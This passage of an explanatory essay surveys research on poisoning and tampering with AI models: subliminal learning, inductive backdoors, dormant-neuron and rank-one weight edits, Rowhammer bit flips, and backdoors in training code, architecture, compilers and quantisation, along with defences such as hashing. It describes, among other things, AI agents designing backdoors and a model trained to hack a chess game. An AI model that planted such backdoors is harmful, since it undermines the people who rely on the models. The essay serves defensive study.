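A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and *b* alone determines how much it favours owls. A teacher and a student both start at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, then somebody raises the teacher's *b* to 2, which changes its output on number prompts from 3 to 4. Training the student to output 4 raises both its weights equally, to 2.5 and 1.5, so it favours owls more than before. But a different student that starts at *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 outputs 5, so training on the same data lowers its weights to 3.5 and 0.5, and it favours owls less.

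*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence from a small digit classifier that the overlap persists over many steps. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues studied that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning on the lists gives the student a similar vector.

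Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Banerjee and Aarne treat a shared starting point as a requirement, as does *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

That now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists from various teacher models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in its probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and different orders of training data, 19% of students favoured it more than every control did, with a median rise of 0.8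 points. So the effect can occur between different models, but it is usually tiny. It is more robust when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. In that setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

Tang and colleagues also tried to locate the preference within the lists. They replaced the teacher's lists with lists of random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In three variants of one small model, these lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect. In another model family they preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier work on larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Where the frequencies do carry the preference, an inspector can't find it by reading lists one at a time, because no individual list contains it.

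Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the effect with faithful paraphrases of existing text. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it explicitly contradicted the teacher's preference.

### Harmless answers that add up

Number lists are strange training data, and a developer might refuse to use them. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions and answers. As Clarke and colleagues describe one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer requests for a bird species with names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. All 208 names were genuine names from the book, but the model began to respond as if it were the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds.

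Another dataset from Betley and colleagues contained 90 answers about personal details such as taste in music. Each answer was innocuous, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and a model fine-tuned on them adopted his persona. When the researchers marked the 90 examples with a trigger and mixed in 3,000 benign ones, the model adopted the persona only when the trigger was present.

In that case, the trigger was present in the data. An *inductive backdoor* needs neither the trigger nor the behaviour to appear there, because the model infers both by generalising. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they then told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The model had already learned the link between 1984 and those goals in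 pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either inductive backdoors or subliminal learning in training data.

### Clean data that completes the poison

In the language model experiment where Clarke and colleagues' poison worked only after they added clean data, the 5,000 poisoned examples were also lists of numbers. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German generated them in response to requests from a user called Michael. The same model generated the clean lists without those instructions, for users with other names or no name. The name Michael was the trigger, and it made the student model answer in German in 72% of tests, even though the fine-tuning data contained no German words.

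Longer training doesn't explain this, since a student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, gave at most 4%. When the researchers removed names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

Their explanation is the same as for the digits: without clean lists, training tends to link German to the task of continuing numbers and not to the name. A simple regression model puts numbers on this. It predicts that the student will show a fraction

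*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *qn*<sub>c</sub>))

of the teacher's trait when a prompt contains the trigger. Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

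With the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists gives 1/1.315, or 76%. If the added data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3%. With only 100 poisoned lists, 100,000 clean ones bring it to only 6%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this means little because the constants don't come from the experiment. The pattern is right, though, since replacing the clean lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero. The formula doesn't account for why one of the two language models they tested learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

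The old bird names have the same effect. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 600 requests for a bird from a user named Michael, answered with the old names, and it took on the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still current, the share rose to 71.9%.

A third experiment is closer to what developers do. Some developers train a model on examples of cheating with a system prompt that explicitly asks for it, hoping that the model won't cheat without the prompt. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such examples, in which the model games a grading test. With that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the training set was these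 examples and the rest was well-behaved answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that diluting bad data with good can fail to remove misbehaviour and instead hide it until a cue from the training data appears.

Testing a batch of data by itself could therefore miss the batch that corrupts the model. Safety screening has limits too. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported that stress tests had produced harmful training data that passes it.

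### How artificial are these results?

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) address the objection that a preference for owls isn't much of a threat and that a simple prompt could produce it anyway. They taught a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. They also made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered towards cheating.

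The chess student needed the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, and the French backdoor needed either those probabilities or 4.5 million lists. Someone who publishes a text file can't supply the probabilities. But in another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 11,000 written answers to unrelated instructions were enough to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

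Nief and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of *LoRA*, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student fine-tuned with a prompt that called it ChatGPT chose the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in about 13% with no prompt and 1% with Qwen's own prompt.

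Later work partly answers this. Tang and colleagues got a preference to transfer while training all the weights of a small model. Clarke and colleagues did too, but in most of those runs the German faded as training continued. Researchers also disagree about which *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, is needed. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs one that adapts the step size for each weight, but Tang and colleagues made it work without one by using a much higher learning rate.

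Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, though "artefact" seems the wrong word for something that turns up under several training methods. Its fragility makes it a poor tool for an attacker who can't control how the victim trains. This is less reassuring for the developer, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune, and a preference that appears under one system prompt and vanishes under another is the kind that a routine test would miss.

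Cloud and colleagues, and Betley and colleagues, found their effects in GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, which weakens the objection that such results apply only to small models. The bird names affected GPT-4.1 more than they affected smaller public models. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and they haven't tested pre-training or full fine-tuning of larger models. None of these experiments can show how often this happens by accident in a real training run. It might happen, since developers routinely train models on the output of other models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one of several specialised teacher models had an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger without any attacker.

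Whatever the frequency, the experiments rule out treating harmlessness as a property of the data alone. For fine-tuning, the training formula has the starting weights as an extra input:

*w* = *T*(*w*<sub>0</sub>, *D*, code, settings)

In these experiments, whether the same examples did harm depended on the starting model *w*<sub>0</sub>, the training method, and the rest of the training data *D*. A finding that a dataset is safe to train on therefore applies only to the combination tested, so a developer who moves an approved dataset to a new base model has to test the result again.

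## How can a model's weights be changed without touching its data?

Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning pre-training data as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control how the developer filters the data or trains on it. An attacker who can write to the weights avoids that uncertainty and can test the altered model before anyone uses it. Inspecting the training data will not reveal the change. The attacker needs access to the weights in storage, in a computer's memory or in a system that combines weights from many contributors.

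### Replacing the file

The simplest method is to replace the original weights file with another, as the spammer did by overwriting 5 with 6.5. For a large model, the attacker would prepare a complete substitute, perhaps by fine-tuning a copy of the original on poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne call this a *model swap*. It counts as model tampering even if the substitute was trained on poisoned data, because the developer's own data and training were sound and the substitute file introduced the fault.

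Swapping a model's weights file inside a company requires an insider or a break-in. *Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, are an easier target because anyone can download one, alter it and upload the result. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, point out that people who run these models often download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub such as Hugging Face instead of the original release. A malicious version there is one altered file among many legitimate ones.

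### Changing one association

The substitute can also be the original with a small edit. Much of what a language model does is multiply vectors by matrices of weights. At a given layer, a vector *k* represents the text so far, and a matrix *W* turns it into an output *Wk* that later layers use. Some of these matrices behave a little like a lookup table, in which the pattern for a subject goes in and facts about it come out. To change one fact, an editor adds a second matrix, made from two vectors *u* and *v*:

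*W*′ = *W* + *uv*<sup>T</sup>

The layer's output then becomes

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* · *k*)*u*

The vector *v* determines which patterns get a new response, and *u* determines what the layer adds to the response. If a pattern *k* has no overlap with *v*, then *v* · *k* is zero and the output stays the same.

For example, let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The pattern (1, 0) produces (2, 0), and the pattern (0, 1) produces (1, 3). With *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 5), the edited matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (5, 3). The first pattern now produces (2, 5), while the second still produces (1, 3). The output for a pattern that overlaps slightly with *v*, such as (0.1, 1), changes slightly, from (1.2, 3) to (1.2, 3.5). Real models use vectors with thousands of entries, so they can hold a great many patterns that barely overlap.

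The matrix *uv*<sup>T</sup> has rank one because all its rows are multiples of a single vector. A rank-one edit can still change every weight in *W*.

Meng and colleagues used rank-one edits to change facts in language models in 2022. A year later, the company Mithril Security used the method to demonstrate sabotage in a project called PoisonGPT. According to Zeng and colleagues, the company's researchers edited GPT-J-6B, a public model with 6 billion parameters, to produce one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. They showed that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, which means ordinary testing can miss an edit. The harm was limited to one false statement, which anyone who asked the right question could have spotted.

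### Backdoors in idle neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used edits to plant malicious commands in models that run as agents.

Part of each layer consists of *neurons*. A neuron measures how well the current vector matches some pattern and adds its output vector, scaled accordingly, to the model's running result. This resembles the rank-one edit, where *v* · *k* was the measurement and *u* the output. But a neuron has a gate that keeps its contribution near zero unless the match is good, so an edited neuron can affect unrelated inputs much less than a rank-one edit would.

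Some neurons are *dormant*, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. The researchers rewrote a few of these in the final layer so that they stayed inactive on ordinary input but pushed the model towards chosen tokens when a trigger appeared. Each neuron supplies about one token, so six or seven can produce only a short command, but that command can do serious damage by fetching and running a longer program from elsewhere.

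Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using 23 example sessions to adjust them. The model then predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six edited neurons, it predicted the command in 51.0% of triggered sessions after 23 examples and in 83.7% after about 2,400.

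The Qwen model lost little of its ability after the edits. It solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks before the edit and 37 afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 61.7% to 60.4% or 57.5%, depending on the trigger.

These success rates mostly come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked what the model would predict next without letting it act. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration, in which an agent with ten edited neurons worked normally on a server for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside program.

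The 23 examples make it harder to distinguish editing the model from training it. But they belonged to the attacker and affected only the chosen neurons, so the developer's training data could have been free of tampering.

### Edits made by AI agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea of the dormant-neuron attack in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the whole job of designing and making the edits. The researchers used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to attack five open vision-language models, which take both images and text. Three of these screen images for unsafe content, and the other two read text in pictures.

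The agents were not allowed to train the target model. They had to inspect its weights, work out what to change, and design a matching trigger. The trigger had to be a change to an image's pixels too faint for a person to notice. In the screening models, it was meant to make an unsafe image pass as safe. In the other two, it was meant to make the model read "1337" whatever the document contained.

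| Target | Agent | Weights changed | Share of all weights | Success with trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Opus | 23,757 | 0.003% | 93–98% | $23 |
| QwenGuard | Opus | 712,463 | 0.019% | at least 98% | $15 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos | 859,668 | 0.023% | at least 98% | $19 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus | 632,831 | 0.015% | at least 98% | $10 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos | 13,829 | 0.0003% | at least 98% | $29 |
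| PaliGemma | Opus | 404,113 | 0.014% | 100% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus | 57,447 | 0.003% | 78–100% | $21 |

Performance on images without the trigger changed by at most two percentage points. The failures were mostly on tall, narrow images, such as shop receipts. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, in which Mythos was working on LlavaGuard.

The number of altered weights is a poor guide to an edit's effect. On ShieldGemma 2, the Mythos edit was about 46 times smaller than the Opus edit and worked almost equally well. The Opus edit changed the final layer to favour the answer "safe". The Mythos edit changed the part that processes images, so that a picture with the trigger looked like a blank grey one to the rest of the model.

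Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, found much the same for language models, at an average cost of $1.74 per run. Their editing model arrived at both rank-one changes and single-neuron edits, and it edited the final layer in 17 of 18 runs. The edited models responded to the trigger 99.2% of the time on average. Together, these experiments suggest that editing a backdoor into an open model no longer takes much money or expertise, though the attacker still has to get somebody to run the edited file.

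### Flipping bits in memory

A computer copies the weights from their file into memory before it runs the model, and an attacker may be able to corrupt that copy while the file stays intact. How much damage one wrong bit does depends on where it falls. The common 16-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. For ordinary values, the number they represent is

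± (1 + *m*/1024) × 2<sup>*e* − 15</sup>

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary), since 2<sup>14 − 15</sup> = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 30 (11110) and the weight to 2<sup>30 − 15</sup> = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit would change the weight only to about 0.5005. Depending on its position, a single flipped bit can therefore make one weight outweigh everything else in a layer or have no noticeable effect.

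Attackers can cause such flips with *Rowhammer*, a technique that accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that cells in nearby rows lose their charge. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card.

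They tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each combination of flip and classifier, they made 50 attempts, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. One of these cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier from 80.26% to 0.02%, and the other cut it to 0.08%. Across all five classifiers, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to less than 0.1%. The two flips that hit the fraction never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

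The attack worked only if the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim and have data in the same bank of memory, which is possible when cloud customers take turns on one card. *Error correction* also had to be off, because it stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit in each block. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on two other cards, including the A100, a server GPU with a different kind of memory. None of the flips they found would have hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

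The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on error correction. In tests on the A6000, error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

A year later, error correction was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 in the first attack. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same block. Error correction can detect two flips but not repair them, and it may change three into another wrong value. With error correction on, the researchers crashed an A6000 about once an hour and took control of the computer it was in, which could let an attacker overwrite a model's weights directly.

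NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with limits on which parts of the host computer's memory a GPU can reach, according to OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. Updating the GPU's driver does not fully fix the problem. The newer attack failed on the server-type memory the researchers tested, so the evidence so far applies more to workstation cards than to the hardware used to train the largest models.

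### Faulty chips

The same corruption can happen without an attacker. A defective chip may get some calculations wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, so at that rate about 16 would have been faulty. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), cites figures from two training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to such faults, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's count excludes any faults that nobody traced. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that training pushes chips hard enough to bring out defects that factory tests would probably miss.

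To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had rejected because of these faults. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that made any two healthy machines produce identical results. Any difference between the two trained models therefore came from the fault.

Individual results were sometimes wrong by a factor of more than 100, but errors were rare on most machines. The largest gradient error in a single training step was 5.1% of the gradient's true size on one machine and below 2% on 12 of the 15. Over longer pre-training, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy machines, even though the loss stayed similar. During fine-tuning, some faulty machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the weights completely.

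The drift is more troubling than the jumps, because a developer watching the loss wouldn't notice it. Small faults are also hard to catch as they happen. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested an alarm on two small language models by corrupting values during training. The alarm caught 78% and 86% of faults that affected 100,000 values, but only 41% and 43% of those that affected ten. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

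### Malicious updates in shared training

In *federated learning*, many participants train one model without pooling their data. Each hospital or phone, for example, trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the change in the weights. A central server then averages the changes from all *n* participants:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* + (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

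Suppose ten companies share the spam filter, its threshold is 5, and the server averages the changes they send. If nine companies report no change and the tenth sends +15, the threshold rises by 15/10 = 1.5 to 6.5. The tenth company didn't need any training data, genuine or poisoned, because the server receives only the number it sends.

The server can't determine whether a participant calculated its update from genuine mail, calculated it from poisoned mail or made it up. The method is therefore a borderline case between data poisoning and model tampering. Participants are allowed to change the weights, but only by training honestly on their own data.

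Limiting the size of each update helps. If the server caps every change at 0.5, a dishonest company can move the threshold by only 0.05 per round, and the honest companies will start to push it back as spam gets through. As with poisoned data, though, they push back much less against a backdoor. Some systems encrypt each update so that the server sees only the total. This protects the participants' privacy but makes it harder to check or limit what any one of them sends.

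### Do small edits leave visible traces?

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority than data poisoning because they expect changes such as pruning and added noise to be easy to detect. Pruning sets weights to zero, and somebody can find the zeros. Noise changes weights at random, which raises the loss sharply compared with the values a developer recorded at earlier checkpoints.

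This is a good argument about crude damage. It would apply to a flipped exponent bit too, since a classifier that is almost always wrong doesn't stay in service for long. But it doesn't cover edits designed to leave ordinary behaviour alone. PoisonGPT was already a counterexample in 2023. In the dormant-neuron experiments, after about 2,400 examples, Zeng and colleagues' edited Nemotron model differed from the original by an average *KL divergence* (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are) of 0.0022 on sessions without the trigger. On text written by the original model, the edit raises the loss per token by roughly the same amount, which a developer would have great difficulty seeing on a loss curve.

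Hiding an edit this way takes some care. Before the researchers refined their edits, the divergence in one setting was 6.9, which would be obvious. Even the refined edits leave unusual patterns in the weights, and a detector the researchers built from such patterns flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. Banerjee and Aarne may therefore be right that direct changes are detectable, but detecting a careful edit takes a different kind of test from the ones they describe.

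They are concerned about model swaps, however, and recommend checksums (hashes) of the weights as the most promising defence. Replacing the original file with an edited one is also a model swap, and differs from their example only in that the attacker made the substitute by editing instead of training. So they rank small edits too low, but the defence they propose still works against such edits.

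Access would be a better reason to rank data poisoning first, since outsiders can put text on the web, whereas a leading developer guards its weights. For open-weight models, access is a reason to rank weight tampering first. Anyone can download the weights, spend less than $30 on an edit and publish the result, without getting any documents past a filter. Banerjee and Aarne limit their analysis to the most advanced models, where their ranking is easier to defend.

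### What a hash comparison catches

A hash detects small changes as well as large ones. If an attacker alters just one of ShieldGemma 2's 4.3 billion weights, the file's hash no longer matches. Preserving the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't help the attacker avoid detection, because the check doesn't depend on behaviour.

As with the vandalised Wikipedia articles, though, a hash taken after the damage will match the damaged weights. Edits an insider made before the hash was taken will therefore pass every later check, as will weights that a faulty chip corrupted during training. Someone who publishes a backdoored model can publish a matching hash with it. In federated learning, the weights are supposed to change in every round, so a mismatch with the previous round's hash is not evidence of tampering.

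Compressed and fine-tuned versions pose a similar problem, since their hashes are expected to differ from the original's. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the weights of such versions with those of the model the publisher says it started from. Legitimate fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, while the backdoor Zeng and colleagues built changes a few vectors by a lot. The comparison requires the publisher to name the right starting model, and it may work less well against an edit spread thinly across a whole matrix, as a rank-one change can be.

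Checking the model file can't detect bits flipped in memory, because the file is still correct. Reloading the model from the file would remove the fault, but an operator who checks the hash only when loading the model has no reason to reload it until something goes wrong. Detecting the change would require rechecking the copy in memory while the model is running.

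## What besides the weights decides how a model behaves?

A model can misbehave even if the operator rechecks the copy in memory and finds every weight correct, because weights do nothing until other software uses them. In the spam filter, that software included the line of code that added 1.5 to the threshold. A large language model depends on much more code. Some of it runs before the weights exist, some when a person prepares the model for a particular machine, and some every time a user asks a question.

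### Training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by altering only the part of the training program that calculates the loss. When training reaches a batch of genuine examples, their code makes altered copies that contain a trigger and carry a label of the attacker's choice. It works out the model's loss on these as well, and passes a mixture of the two losses to the rest of the program:

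ℓ = α<sub>1</sub>ℓ<sub>genuine</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>ℓ<sub>backdoor</sub>

Training then lowers this total as usual, and the model learns both tasks. The poisoned copies exist only briefly in memory, so anyone who inspects the dataset finds nothing wrong.

The attack is "blind" because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. That makes the mixture hard to set. If α<sub>2</sub> is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model performs badly on its ordinary task. The code therefore calculates the balance during training from the gradients of the two losses.

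Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an image classifier this way on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs. Its accuracy was 65.3%, the same as that of a classifier trained with unmodified code, but it also labeled 99% of pictures containing a small pattern of pixels as "hen". A second model, which judged whether film reviews were positive, had an ordinary accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 91.4% without the attack. It called 98% of reviews positive if they mentioned Ed Wood, a director known for bad films. Any reviewer who names Wood triggers this backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to alter an input after training.

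The hash of the dataset and the hash of the weights taken when training finished would both match. An auditor who reran the training with the same code would get the same backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspecting the code can find attacks of this kind. But in the three popular open-source code collections they looked at, the automated tests checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, not its value.

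Reading source code can also fail to reveal sabotage. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture on ordinary software, describes a sabotaged *compiler*, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. According to *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, a short summary of the lecture, the compiler added a secret way in when it translated the program that checks passwords. When it translated a new copy of itself, it added the code for inserting that way in and for repeating this step in later copies. The source code of the password program and the compiler could then be clean, and the finished programs would still be compromised. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you "did not totally create yourself", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015).

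In both attacks, someone checks the input but overlooks the tool that processes it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use compromised training code to produce a backdoored model from clean data, and Thompson uses a compromised compiler to produce a backdoored program from clean source code. The two attacks could be combined in a compiler that alters the training program as it translates it, so a developer with clean data and clean training code could still get a backdoored model.

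Attackers have already compromised software that developers use to train models. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. The standard installer installed the malicious package instead of the real one. The package stole user names and files. There is no sign that it interfered with anyone's training, but a package in that position probably could have.

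### Architecture

A developer might keep a downloaded model's architecture but discard its weights and train new ones from random starting values. This removes any backdoor in the weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built a backdoor into the architecture itself, so it survives retraining.

They added a path that runs from the input image directly to a late layer and contains only fixed operations, with no weights to train. One part of the path responds to white pixels in a small region and another to black pixels, and the path multiplies the two responses. The product is large only where both colours occur close together, as they do in a tiny checkerboard, which is the trigger. If *h* is what the layer would normally receive and *g*(*x*) is the output of the extra path for image *x*, the layer now receives

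*h* + *g*(*x*)

Without the trigger, *g*(*x*) is close to zero and the network behaves like an ordinary one, so honest training has almost nothing to correct, much as clean messages don't cause training to change the weight *b* in the backdoored spam filter. With the trigger, *g*(*x*) is large enough to outweigh everything the network has learned.

The researchers compared the architectural backdoor with two backdoors in the weights, one from poisoned data and one from direct editing. They took models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. The edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the poisoned one faded more slowly, but the architectural one remained. Then they reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities. The trigger had no effect on the two networks whose backdoors had been in the weights. It reduced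 the network with the architectural backdoor to random guessing, and in one set of examples that network identified everybody as Will Smith.

With this design, the attacker could make the network fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. A reviewer can also look for a direct connection from input to output. The backdoored network was somewhat less accurate on ordinary faces.

Later work has extended the idea to language models. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, added one component that detects a trigger and another that injects noise, and report that the backdoor survives both fine-tuning and retraining. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, gave the attacker control over what goes wrong. Their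 code adds a fixed vector *s* to the model's internal state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *sT*(*x*)

Here *T*(*x*) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The *s* that makes a model refuse harmless requests is the difference between its average internal state on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, calculated from only 32 of each. With the word "image" as the trigger, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL refused every question in two test sets. LLaVA, an open model, refused 98.7% of one set and 99.8% of the other. Neither model became less accurate on questions without the trigger.

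Fine-tuning can't weaken *T*, because *T* contains nothing to train. Retraining from scratch would probably defeat this version, since *s* describes a direction inside one trained model and would mean little in another. So the attacker gains control over the behaviour but may lose the durability of the 2022 design.

Briglia and colleagues wrote the trigger detector as ordinary arithmetic because a reviewer would notice an explicit "if" statement. Users also have little reason to suspect a model that comes with its own code. To load one from Hugging Face, they must turn on a setting that lets the publisher's code run, but legitimate models from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce require it too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that no mainstream benchmark contains networks with known malicious structures, so it is hard to measure how well any method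 detects them.

### Compilers and rounding

A compiler can change a model's behaviour without being sabotaged as Thompson's was. Deep learning compilers convert a model into a fast program for a particular chip, and often rearrange the arithmetic to save time. This can change the result, because a computer rounds after each step. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

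Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared models before and after compilation with three widely used compilers. None of the compiled models gave exactly the same numbers as the original, but the differences were tiny, and both versions chose the same answer on all 100 random test inputs.

The researchers then built models that magnify the difference. Networks contain steps that let a value through only if it is high enough, so a tiny error at the cut-off can greatly change everything that follows. Across six models, the trigger did nothing before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the models' answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attacker didn't alter the compiler, and a developer who tested only the uncompiled model would have had no reason to reject it.

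Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. They began with inputs on which a model's two best answers were almost tied, then isolated the features that made compilation change the result. The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody had planted these triggers and many things can change an answer when the top two are that close. Still, it shows that the version a developer tested and the version users receive may give different answers, even when nobody intended it.

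Reducing a model's precision, or *quantisation*, causes larger changes. People do it to fit a big model on a small computer. Suppose a phone can store the spam filter's threshold only as a whole number, so any threshold between 5.5 and 6.5 becomes 6. An attacker could publish a filter with a threshold of 5.6, which blocks the message scoring 6, just as the original did. On the phone the threshold becomes 6, and the message passes because its score is no longer above the threshold.

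In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used the same freedom in language models with billions of weights. They first trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping most weights within ranges that would probably round to the same values as before. They targeted GGUF, a popular family of formats that chooses its rounding scale separately for each small block of weights, which makes the exact ranges impractical to calculate. Earlier attacks needed those exact ranges, but the researchers found that rough estimates were enough.

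In tests across three models and nine levels of compression, quantised models wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than full-precision versions, and inserted content chosen by the attacker up to 85.0 points more often. Unjustified refusals rose by up to 30.1 points. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes another way to train such models, aimed at simpler rounding methods.

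This attack begins with tampered weights, so it belongs partly with the edits and swaps described earlier. But the person who quantises the model may be an honest volunteer, and the published weights may pass every behavioural test. To catch the attack, developers have to test the quantised version they will run.

### Malware and chat templates

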